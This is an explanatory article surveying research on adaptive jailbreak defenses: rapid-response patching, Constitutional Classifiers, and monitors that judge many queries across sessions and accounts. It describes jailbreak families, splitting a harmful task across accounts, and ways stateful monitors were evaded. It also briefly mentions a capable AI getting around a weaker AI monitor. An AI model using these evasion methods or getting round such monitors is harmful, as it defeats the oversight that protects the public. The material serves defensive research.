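# Anthropic's Call for Jailbreak Defenses That Adapt After Attacks

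## What Anthropic recommended and what counts as an adaptive defense

In AI safety, an adaptive defense is an AI model safeguard whose behavior depends on earlier queries or attacks. Most safeguards on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are not adaptive. Developers build them before release, and an attack that works once will keep working until someone intervenes. On January 10, 2025, the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked other researchers for more work on adaptive defenses. The request takes up only a few lines of a long blog post, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), and covers two kinds of work: patching an attack quickly after someone has used it, and monitoring sets of queries instead of single ones.

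### Jailbreaks and the classifiers that block them

Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making chemical or biological weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to produce content it should refuse. Some jailbreaks use extremely long prompts, and others use an unusual writing style. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of a research paper with the same name, traced this general kind of attack back more than ten years and said the company knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. In 2026, Anthropic still held that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defenses.

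Some jailbreaks matter much more than others. Someone who wants to make a weapon but lacks the training needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions, so a trick that works on one question leaves them stuck at the next. The bigger worry is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a whole domain and effectively leaves the model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's summary, adds that the strategy must work reliably and produce highly detailed, specific answers.

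Sharma and colleagues also give a toy calculation in which a harmful process takes N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. That was roughly the success rate of the best participant in their red teaming (attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses). For ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, as they say, because real steps are not independent and a partial answer is worth something. But it shows why a defense can be useful without stopping every attack.

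A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A company can replace it without retraining the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues turned to classifiers partly because training a model directly on successful attacks did not generalize reliably, for example from text to code. Classifiers require extra computation on every message and block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. A classifier that refused everything would stop every jailbreak, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate.

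### The text of the recommendation

Anthropic compiled its recommendations by asking members of the team to describe open problems they thought important, then sorting the answers into broad categories. It called the result a "tasting menu". The list comes with no funding, and according to its introduction, it is incomplete and does not represent what the team is working on, coordinating or supporting.

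Whatever the status of the post, Anthropic was interested in the problem. The team said it researches some of the areas itself, and this is one of them. Two months before the post, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper partly from Anthropic, tested ways to block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In February 2025 Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team, which included Peng, to work on jailbreak robustness and monitoring, among other things.

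The team lists "adaptive defenses" under adversarial robustness, the problem of keeping an AI system behaving as intended while an attacker tries to make it misbehave. The attacker is usually a person using a jailbreak, but the team also mentions a sophisticated AI trying to get around a weaker AI monitor, so the request covers somewhat more than chatbot misuse.

Anthropic objects that people commonly treat defense as "a pre-deployment problem", making the model more robust before release and leaving the defenses as they are afterward. An adversary can then keep adjusting to defenses that don't change. Anthropic contrasts this with less-explored research on defenses that "depend on prior model and adversary behavior", and gives two directions.

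Inter-query defenses judge a set of queries together. The team has two reasons to expect this to help. An attacker will probably try many prompts before one works, which leaves a record of failed attempts. A malicious task may also need many harmful outputs, so even a successful attacker has to send more queries. But a provider receives an enormous number of queries from all its users. A useful method would have to pick out the few that belong together, then infer the larger task from small parts that may look innocent.

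Rapid response means detecting a new jailbreak in use and quickly updating the safeguards to block it and similar ones. Anthropic's team asks whether anyone can design systems that patch working attacks quickly. It also asks for a patch so good that the adversary "gains no useful information from the attack".

That last request has two possible meanings. The information could be the harmful content. If a project needs thirty answers and the patch arrives after the third, the attacker has only a fragment, which may be worthless. The information could also concern the defense. An attacker whose prompt worked yesterday and fails today has learned that the idea behind it was sound and can start altering it, so the patch has to cover versions that nobody has tried yet. A patch that comes after a successful attack can't fully achieve either goal, because the attacker has already read the answer.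 A defender can still reduce the value of the attack, but the team does not say how much of a reduction would be enough.

### Static and adaptive, more exactly

Let *x* be one conversation between a user and the model. A static defense computes a verdict *d*(*x*), and *d* doesn't change after release. An adaptive defense computes *d*(*x*, *h*), where *h* is a record of earlier queries, from this user or others, and earlier attacks.

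The two proposals use the record differently. An inter-query defense uses it to judge each prompt, so the same prompt may pass when it comes alone and fail as the fortieth in a suspicious series. Rapid response uses it to change the rule. After an observed attack, the defender fits a new *d*, which may well judge each exchange without using earlier ones.

By this definition, almost any commercial safeguard is adaptive over a long enough period, since companies retrain between versions. Rapid response is a separate research topic because the defender has to adapt quickly and from very few examples.

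"Adaptive" also describes attacks, which causes some confusion. An adaptive attack is tuned to a known defense, which may itself be static. For example, Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to the people they paid to break it, so the attackers could tailor their attacks to classifiers that could not adapt in response.

Adversarial training before release is more similar to an adaptive defense. Developers collect attacks, or have a language model invent them, and train on the results. Anthropic's phrase about prior adversary behavior, read literally, would cover this too. But the attacks come from the laboratory, and the learning stops when the product ships, which is what the team complained about. Peng and colleagues make a related distinction between automated red teaming, which looks for novel and diverse attacks, and their own technique, jailbreak proliferation,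 in which a language model writes many variants of an already observed jailbreak.

In the same blog post's section on AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to), the team suggests another defense that counts as adaptive. A detector would flag unusual inputs, and people would inspect and label them, then later use the labels to improve the monitor's coverage.

### Constitutional Classifiers as a test case

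The paper by Sharma and colleagues is dated January 31, 2025, three weeks after the recommendations. The recommendation was therefore not based on the published classifier results, but the work must already have been well under way, since the red teaming alone took two months.

The method starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes queries and answers for every category in the rules. The team translates and paraphrases this synthetic data and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains two classifiers on this data and a pool of harmless material. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer while the model is still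 writing it.

This streaming output classifier is trained on labels that describe whole answers, but it has to judge each answer before it is complete. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold. Because one high estimate is enough to stop the answer, it makes sense to train on the highest estimate so far instead of the current one. Doing that from the beginning can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token. The team therefore blended the two, raising the weight on the highest estimate so far from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

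It seems fair to call Constitutional Classifiers a static defense that suits an adaptive process. The classifiers and thresholds are fixed at release, so earlier attacks don't affect later decisions. The classifiers are unusually easy to change, because someone can edit a rule, generate new data and retrain without collecting examples by hand. The team adapted them this way when it noticed weaknesses during development. But people have to detect new jailbreaks and start the retraining, because the system does neither.

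The results are dated, since the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, but they show what a static defense can do. Through HackerOne, a firm that runs bounty programs for security flaws, the team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team estimates that they spent over 3,000 hours trying. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model, and none of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. When full detail was required, no report contained more than five. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

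But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product. A later version, built only for chemical weapons, was far more practical. It refused over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It used 23.7% more compute and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was small partly because this version covered only chemical weapons. With the broader constitution for all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

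In these automated tests, no single way of transforming a prompt had got the model to answer all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic then let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

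This result is the most instructive for the adaptive case because Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target. Anthropic pointed out that in real use it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a hole. That is a modest version of both proposals in the recommendation. Nobody tried it, so we don't know whether it would have stopped the winners. The challenge was also easier than real life in one respect, since participants had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough, which someone who actually wanted a weapon would not have.

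A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. The team began with more attacks and found a common weakness in the old design, which checked prompts and answers separately. An attacker could split or disguise the harmful material until neither side looked bad alone. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The attacks still worked well enough to worry about, so the team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt.

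This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the remaining work went into reducing that compute. In the final system, a linear probe checks every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no compute. When its score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also checks the exchange, and the decision combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues call this two-stage checking adaptive computation, which uses "adaptive" in another sense. The amount of checking depends on the current exchange and not on earlier attacks, so the defense remains static.

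They compared the systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per thousand queries | Compute relative to old design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, retrained | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
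| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are clear. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. It also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when the comparison is with the retrained old design in the same table as the 0.05% figure, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

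The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the last row. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and if discoveries are independent, there is about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. The difference from the two-stage version could easily be chance. The bounty rules and the questions also changed over the same period.

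The results for universal jailbreaks are somewhat clearer. Red teamers found four that made the old design give answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimate. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty program also found none that drew fully detailed answers from the two-stage version. But according to a footnote, experts outside the program did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

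Attackers also have automated tools, and a defense that doesn't change gives them time to use them. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic's account of its work with government testers, describes how the testers' automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards. People did that work, as they did the redesign that appeared eleven months after the public challenge. Peng and colleagues wanted to know how much of the work a program could do by itself, starting from a single observed attack.

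## Rapid response: blocking a class of attacks after seeing one example

The method that Peng and colleagues tested starts when a provider discovers that someone has gotten a harmful answer out of a model. A language model then writes many new jailbreaks in the same style, and a program updates the safeguards using the original attack, the new variants and a set of harmless requests. If the update works, the next person who tries the same idea gets a refusal, even if they ask for something different in different words.

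Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider can recognize a harmful answer only after sending it. A thorough check may take too much computation, delay text that the user expects to see as the model writes it, or need a human reviewer.

### Why one example has to become a thousand

A single jailbreak combines a strategy with one particular harmful request. A classifier trained on that example alone can't distinguish the two, so it may learn to block the request but miss the strategy. Jailbreak proliferation addresses this by generating new prompts that apply the same strategy to different requests. The team showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, one observed jailbreak and a different harmful goal. They instructed the model to summarize the strategy, then write a new prompt that used it for the new goal. The team repeated this 1,000 times per strategy, across many goals.

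The updates worked even though some variants were flawed. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions had become a request for a device that warns the community of an emergency.

To measure the effect of the variants, the team kept to one observed attack per strategy and changed the number of variants. When there were fewer than 1,000, it repeated examples to keep the training set the same size. With no variants, attacks on the best defense, a fine-tuned classifier, succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Because the amount of training data was the same, this ninefold improvement must come from the variety of the examples.

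Using a better model to write the variants mattered less. The team tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut attacks' success rate against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, though some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. It barely helped the other defenses.

### The benchmark and the five defenses

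The team's benchmark, RapidResponseBench, uses six families of published attacks. In PAIR, a second model rewrites a prompt until it works. ReNeLLM hides the harmful request inside another task, and Skeleton Key persuades the model to change its rules. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of bad behavior, Crescendo gradually steers a conversation toward the request, and Cipher encodes the request.

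Each family includes in-distribution attacks, which are of the same kind as those the defense has observed, and out-of-distribution attacks, which are altered versions it has not seen. For example, the altered versions use a different code or put more examples in the prompt. They simulate an attacker changing a jailbreak after a patch. The training attacks and the two test sets each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so memorizing the requests would not help a defense.

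The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. To measure false positives, the team used WildChat, a public collection of real requests to ChatGPT, excluding those that automatic filters flagged as inappropriate.

| Defense | What it does with the observed attacks and variants | How it did |
|---|---|---|
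| Generated text filters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a search pattern for each one, and any match blocks the prompt | Very good on attacks of the same kind, much weaker on altered ones |
| Fine-tuned input classifier | Llama Guard 2 gets further training on them and on an equal number of harmless requests | Best on both kinds, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Classifier on embeddings | A simple statistical model learns to separate them from harmless requests, using lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
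| Examples in the classifier's prompt | Llama Guard 2 sees the five most similar ones before it judges a new prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than the filters did |
| Protective suffix | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a reminder of the model's principles, which the system adds to similar prompts | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

After seeing one example from each family, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% in-distribution and 93.6% out-of-distribution, averaged over the models. So of 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before the update, about 4 would still succeed if they were of the same kind as the example, or about 64 if the attacker had altered them. If attempts are independent, someone with an altered jailbreak now needs roughly 16 times as many tries for each success. That is a serious hindrance, but a person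 with an automated tool can make that many attempts unless the provider notices the many failures.

The false-positive figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The team set the classifier's threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before, and refusals on WildChat rose only slightly. But the harmless training data also came from WildChat, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on. Peng and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit came from fitting the classifier to WildChat. The automatic filters had probably also removed many of the borderline requests that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

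### What the benchmark leaves out

The altered attacks are the weakest part of the test because the team prepared them in advance, so nobody got to try a prompt on the updated system, see it fail and change it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may be able to design attacks that exploit its peculiarities, and say this needs more research.

Detection also never fails in the benchmark. Llama 3 70B decides whether an attack has succeeded, and the defense receives only successful attacks. A real provider would miss some jailbreaks and so never patch them. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The guard reads only prompts, whereas Constitutional Classifiers, published a few months later, also check answers. A large percentage cut is probably easier to achieve when starting from a guard that weak.

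RapidResponseBench also doesn't include a family that the defense has never seen. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tried this with a fixed classifier in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on every type of jailbreak but one, then tested it on that one. In five tests, it caught between 92% and 100% of the jailbreaks. It did worst on prompts that make an ethical argument for breaking the rules, which had the least in common with the rest.

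This result may overstate how many new attacks a static classifier catches, and so understate the need for rapid response. Three of the five types were close relatives, so the training data for each of those still included something similar. Most of the type labels also came from another set of classifiers, whose accuracy was only somewhere above 80%, so some examples of the supposedly unseen type had probably slipped into training.

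### Updating a defense without retraining it

Later methods keep the basic loop but change what gets updated. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, object that frequent fine-tuning is expensive, can make a model forget other skills, and may require a separate run for every model. These objections apply more strongly to retraining a chatbot than to Peng and colleagues' best defense, which retrains only a small guard that can protect several models.

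Their alternative, Safety Context Retrieval, starts with a pool of 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. When someone reports a new attack, the developer adds examples of it with safe answers. For every incoming prompt, the system finds the most similar entries and gives them to the model as examples of what to refuse. This resembles the benchmark defense that puts examples in the classifier's prompt, except that it gives them directly to the protected model.

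With 100 examples per attack, the average success rate on three models fell from 58.3% to 9.7% for ReNeLLM, from 53.4% to 20.4% for Skeleton Key, and from 13.3% to zero for a translation attack. The proportional cuts for ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key are smaller than Peng and colleagues' averages, even though this defense used a hundred times as many examples, but the two set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison. The defense avoids retraining, but it increased the time to produce answers on a general knowledge test from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds.

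*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that stores rules instead of examples. The system starts with an empty memory. After each answer, the model rates how harmful the answer was from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or higher, the model writes a rule that describes the attack's form but not its topic. The system classifies each new prompt by its form, retrieves up to two matching rules, and decides whether to answer, refuse gently, or refuse outright. It doesn't need variants of the attack, because the model generalizes when it writes the rule.

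This seems to work very quickly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of an attack that disguises requests as code fell from 58.0% to 1.9%, including the early attempts that got through while the memory was empty. On a Gemini model, success rates for all four attacks Hu and Hooi tried were close to zero after the first batch of 20 prompts. However, they fed the system one family of attack at a time, so it always faced more of what it had just learned. Real traffic mixes attacks together and consists mostly of harmless requests.

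The system refused more harmless requests as its memory grew, although Hu and Hooi write that this did not happen. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process, wrong refusals rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had met all four families. Hu and Hooi blame the part that classifies prompts, which mistakes some of these questions for attacks. That may well be right, but those mistakes cause a refusal only when they trigger a rule in memory, so each new rule gives them another chance to cause one.

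### Finding the attack in the first place

RapidResponseBench gives the defense its first example, but the system that Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built in *GuardrailAgent* has to find its own. An input agent compares prompts with known jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack methods, and an output agent checks the model's answers. When the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection of known jailbreaks.

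The input agent started with an empty collection and no outside material, and its detection rate rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 attack prompts on average, or roughly ten for each of the nine kinds of attack in the mix. It soon caught nearly all attacks that reuse a fixed template but did much worse on PAIR and a similar method, both of which use a second model to keep changing the wording. Proliferation might help here, since GuardrailAgent stores the attacks it has caught and does not write variants of them.

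The loop can only learn from attacks the output agent catches. In the fully stocked version, the input agent missed 13.7% of the jailbreaks that drew out harmful answers, and the output agent caught only 15.9% of the ones the input agent missed. This version detected 93.9% of attacks on one model overall, but its library already contained papers describing several of the attack methods in the test. All three target models were old ones that Chang and colleagues had picked because their built-in safety was weak.

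The method most similar to Peng and colleagues' is in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. People at the company collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak or harmful topic and confirm that the threat is real. Several language models then write about 4,000 training examples for the guardrail, half of them harmless. If the jailbreak puts requests into classical Chinese, the harmless half includes innocent questions in classical Chinese, so the guardrail doesn't just learn to block the style. Peng and colleagues used ordinary harmless requests, which don't teach that distinction.

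The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones, and trains a new guardrail on everything it has kept so far. The score is F1, which falls when a guardrail misses threats or blocks harmless traffic. A new version ships if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. For requests that facilitate gambling, the score rose from 52.4 with the original guardrail to 98.6 after the relevant update.

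An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of Sangfor's 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language that the variant-writing models are weak in, and people took over. A rapid response at Sangfor currently takes about a day, plus the time people need to notice a threat and collect 30 examples of it.

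Detecting a new attack can be harder than adapting to it. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier one that updates itself when prompts look unusual. Two of their six test threats involved misinformation in ordinary-looking text. AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged either threat, so the system never adapted to them.

### Attackers who adapt

None of these teams reports a strong test against attackers who study an update and work around it. Chen and colleagues ran PAIR and a similar automated attack, which still succeeded 15.9% and 10.1% of the time, down from 33.3% and 29.8%. But these are general-purpose attacks, not designed to defeat retrieval. Hu and Hooi report that their system withstands an attack that combines several disguises to avoid triggering the rules, but they give no figures. Ming and colleagues show that an updated guardrail recognizes more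 versions of the same threat, including some from published research, but they don't show how attackers responded.

Chang and colleagues made the most explicit attempt at evasion. They had a language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt no longer resembled any in the collection of known jailbreaks. Of the rewritten prompts, 232 got past the comparison with known jailbreaks, 48 got past the whole input agent, and 20, or 1.4% of the 1,440, produced a harmful answer. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time.

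Chang and colleagues reasonably conclude that evading one check is not enough. But an attack that does worse after adapting isn't a very demanding test of the defense. A competent attacker would keep the original wording whenever it worked and choose changes based on whether they produced a harmful answer. In another test, adding text meant to confuse the input agent lowered its detection rate from 93.1% to as low as 85.9%. Chang and colleagues attribute this drop to the added text distorting the original jailbreaks, which may also have made some of them less effective.

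Some evidence comes from the online game Tensor Trust, in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding their account and tried to talk their way into other players' accounts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analyzed 563,349 attack records from 2023 and 2024. After players changed a defense that someone had broken, attacks with similar wording succeeded against them 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to other defenders, though some still got through. These defenders were people editing a few lines of text, so we can't infer from this result how well a retrained classifier would hold up.

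The game does show how quickly a working attack spreads. Players could read every attack against them. Of the attacks that beat them, they used 10.0% on another player within a week. The figure was 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating but had never been used on them. This makes a quick patch more valuable, even one that stops only close copies. Only 7.9% of attacks on other players succeeded, though, and the game also recorded the failures.

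## Monitoring many queries together

Failed attacks are useful to a defender who keeps track of them. A safeguard that evaluates each conversation alone treats a user's thirty-first jailbreak attempt the same as the first. An inter-query defense, the other proposal in the recommendation, would evaluate the attempts together.

Anthropic named two problems, finding related queries and working out what they are for, and both are harder when an attacker splits up a task. For example, someone might ask for a login page in one conversation, a program that sends email in another, and a polite message about resetting passwords in a third. Each request is ordinary, but together they could make a phishing kit. Repeated attempts at one jailbreak are fairly easy to group because they tend to look alike, while the parts of a divided task may have nothing in common except their purpose.

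### Stateful detection in image classification

The idea is older than chatbots. An attacker can often make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing an image very slightly. An attacker who can't see the model's internals can need thousands of queries with nearly identical images to find the right change. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for that series of queries instead of trying to recognize each altered image.

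Their defense stores a numerical summary of every image an account submits. It compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones in the account's history and reports an attack if the average distance is too small. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, an attack becomes expensive.

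Unfortunately, accounts can be cheap, so later defenses such as Blacklight compared each image with those from all users and rejected suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. Blacklight's developers reported that no attack succeeded against it. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that an attacker can learn something from every rejection about which images the defense treats as similar. Attacks that used this information succeeded almost every time against all four defenses they tested, and several attempts to repair the defenses didn't help much.

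This is a discouraging precedent, because a chatbot's refusals also give information away. Chen and Wagner's team suggested waiting a random number of queries before banning a user, which hides what triggered the ban but lets more queries through. Image defenses also had an easier job, because they only had to notice that queries looked alike and never had to infer a task from parts that look different.

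### Monitors for language models

For a language model, the simplest set of queries to monitor is a single conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested a type of monitor from 2025 that rereads the conversation with each new message and judges what the tasks would accomplish together. Their transcripts of AI agents include 582 in which the user splits a harmful task into smaller requests. When monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, this monitor caught 95.6% of the harmful ones. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78.4%.

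They also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. It did in only 16.6% of cases, and in 49.5% for the best monitor. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. An early flag is better than a late one for preventing harm, but the provider has less evidence to justify acting on it.

Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused to do anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives, since no harm followed. These flags may still be useful to an inter-query defense, which should keep a record of failed attempts such as refused requests.

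A user can also start a new conversation for each part of a task. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and has a language model read them together. Harmless prompts therefore can't push suspicious ones out of the monitor's memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama 3 70B scored 0.71 for single prompts and 0.86 for users.

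That is a large improvement, but the defense still made far too many mistakes for automatic bans. When one query in 100 was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the misuse, only 13% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.5% when prompts were judged one at a time. The test was hard because the harmless prompts came from questions about hazardous biology that leading models are willing to answer.

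In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) try to solve the inference problem by having experts list in advance the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components the user has obtained. The system adds these to the user's running list and flags the user when the list covers enough of any one attack. Repeated requests and harmless sessions add nothing to the list, so in principle they can't dilute the evidence.

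In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session alone. A third detector, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, caught 72.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking across sessions, and the difference between Magnet and the third detector could be chance. Magnet held up better when Isak and Dressman flooded the history with copies of one session. But it can recognize only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts, and the attacks in the test covered only two kinds of harm.

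### Looking across accounts

All these monitors require a way to tell which queries come from the same person. Grouping queries by content avoids that requirement. Anthropic's Clio, for example, clusters large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns of use, including coordinated abuse. Repeating this clustering for every new request would take too much time and computation to stop an attack in progress.

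Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a faster method:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the centers of existing clusters.
3. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
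4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material from other sessions, a second language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to block the request.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The team split each cyberattack among several accounts and hid it in harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar refusal rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, and both refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the system blocked any of its requests, so the attacker may have completed some of the work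 before the block.

Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations would also be a lot for a commercial service. Anthropic's latest classifiers refused about 0.05% of real traffic, though they detect different things.

Six red teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions, with full access to the system's workings. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could spread an attack across several clusters, so the team made the system check groups of related clusters. To the team's surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt even after switching accounts. This supports Anthropic's guess that an attacker's many attempts leave a useful record.

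### How weak signals add up

A monitor that misses most harmful queries can still catch most misusers. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a misuser and an ordinary user each send 200 queries. A classifier flags each of the misuser's queries with probability 5% and each of the ordinary user's with probability 0.1%. The provider investigates anyone with at least four flags. If *p* is the probability of a flag, the chance of an investigation is

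1 − Σ C(200, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

This gives about 99% for the misuser and about 55 in a million for the ordinary user. Investigating after a single flag would also catch nearly every misuser, but it would mean investigating 18% of ordinary users.

The calculation assumes flags are independent, but they probably aren't, since someone who finds wording that the classifier misses will keep using it. In the extreme case, the classifier might flag every query from one misuser in twenty and none from the rest. The average flag rate would still be 5%, but the provider would catch only 5% of misusers.

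It also assumes that the provider can connect all 200 queries to one person. If the misuser splits them evenly across ten accounts, the chance that at least one account reaches four flags falls to about 15%.

Finally, misuse is rare. With ten misusers among ten million ordinary users, the provider would investigate about 550 innocent people to find the ten. Human reviewers could reasonably handle that many cases, but if the provider banned everyone flagged automatically, 98% of the bans would be wrong.

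### The argument for monitoring and banning

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris (2024) use similar arithmetic to argue that a company can prevent catastrophic misuse even if people can jailbreak its model. They assume that an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon needs the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, and therefore at least hundreds of queries. For simplicity, their example uses 100. If human reviewers read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries and have a 5% chance of catching each harmful one, the chance of catching the person before the last query is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

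Catching one query is enough in this example because a person checks the flagged query and the consequences are serious. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would remove biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to customers who show identification such as a passport. Several different monitors would check the biology model's traffic. The company would permanently ban anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism and refer them to the FBI. It would also ban people for attempting jailbreaks, so they couldn't keep practicing on the real system.

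If 200 people tried, one would probably get through. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that the company should close the service or greatly strengthen its monitoring once there are more than three open FBI investigations. For cybercrime, they think a company can tolerate many more misses, since the main danger is cheaper labor for hackers and serious damage might take 100,000 queries. But the company couldn't confine cyber skills to a separate model, and might not be able to identify all its customers.

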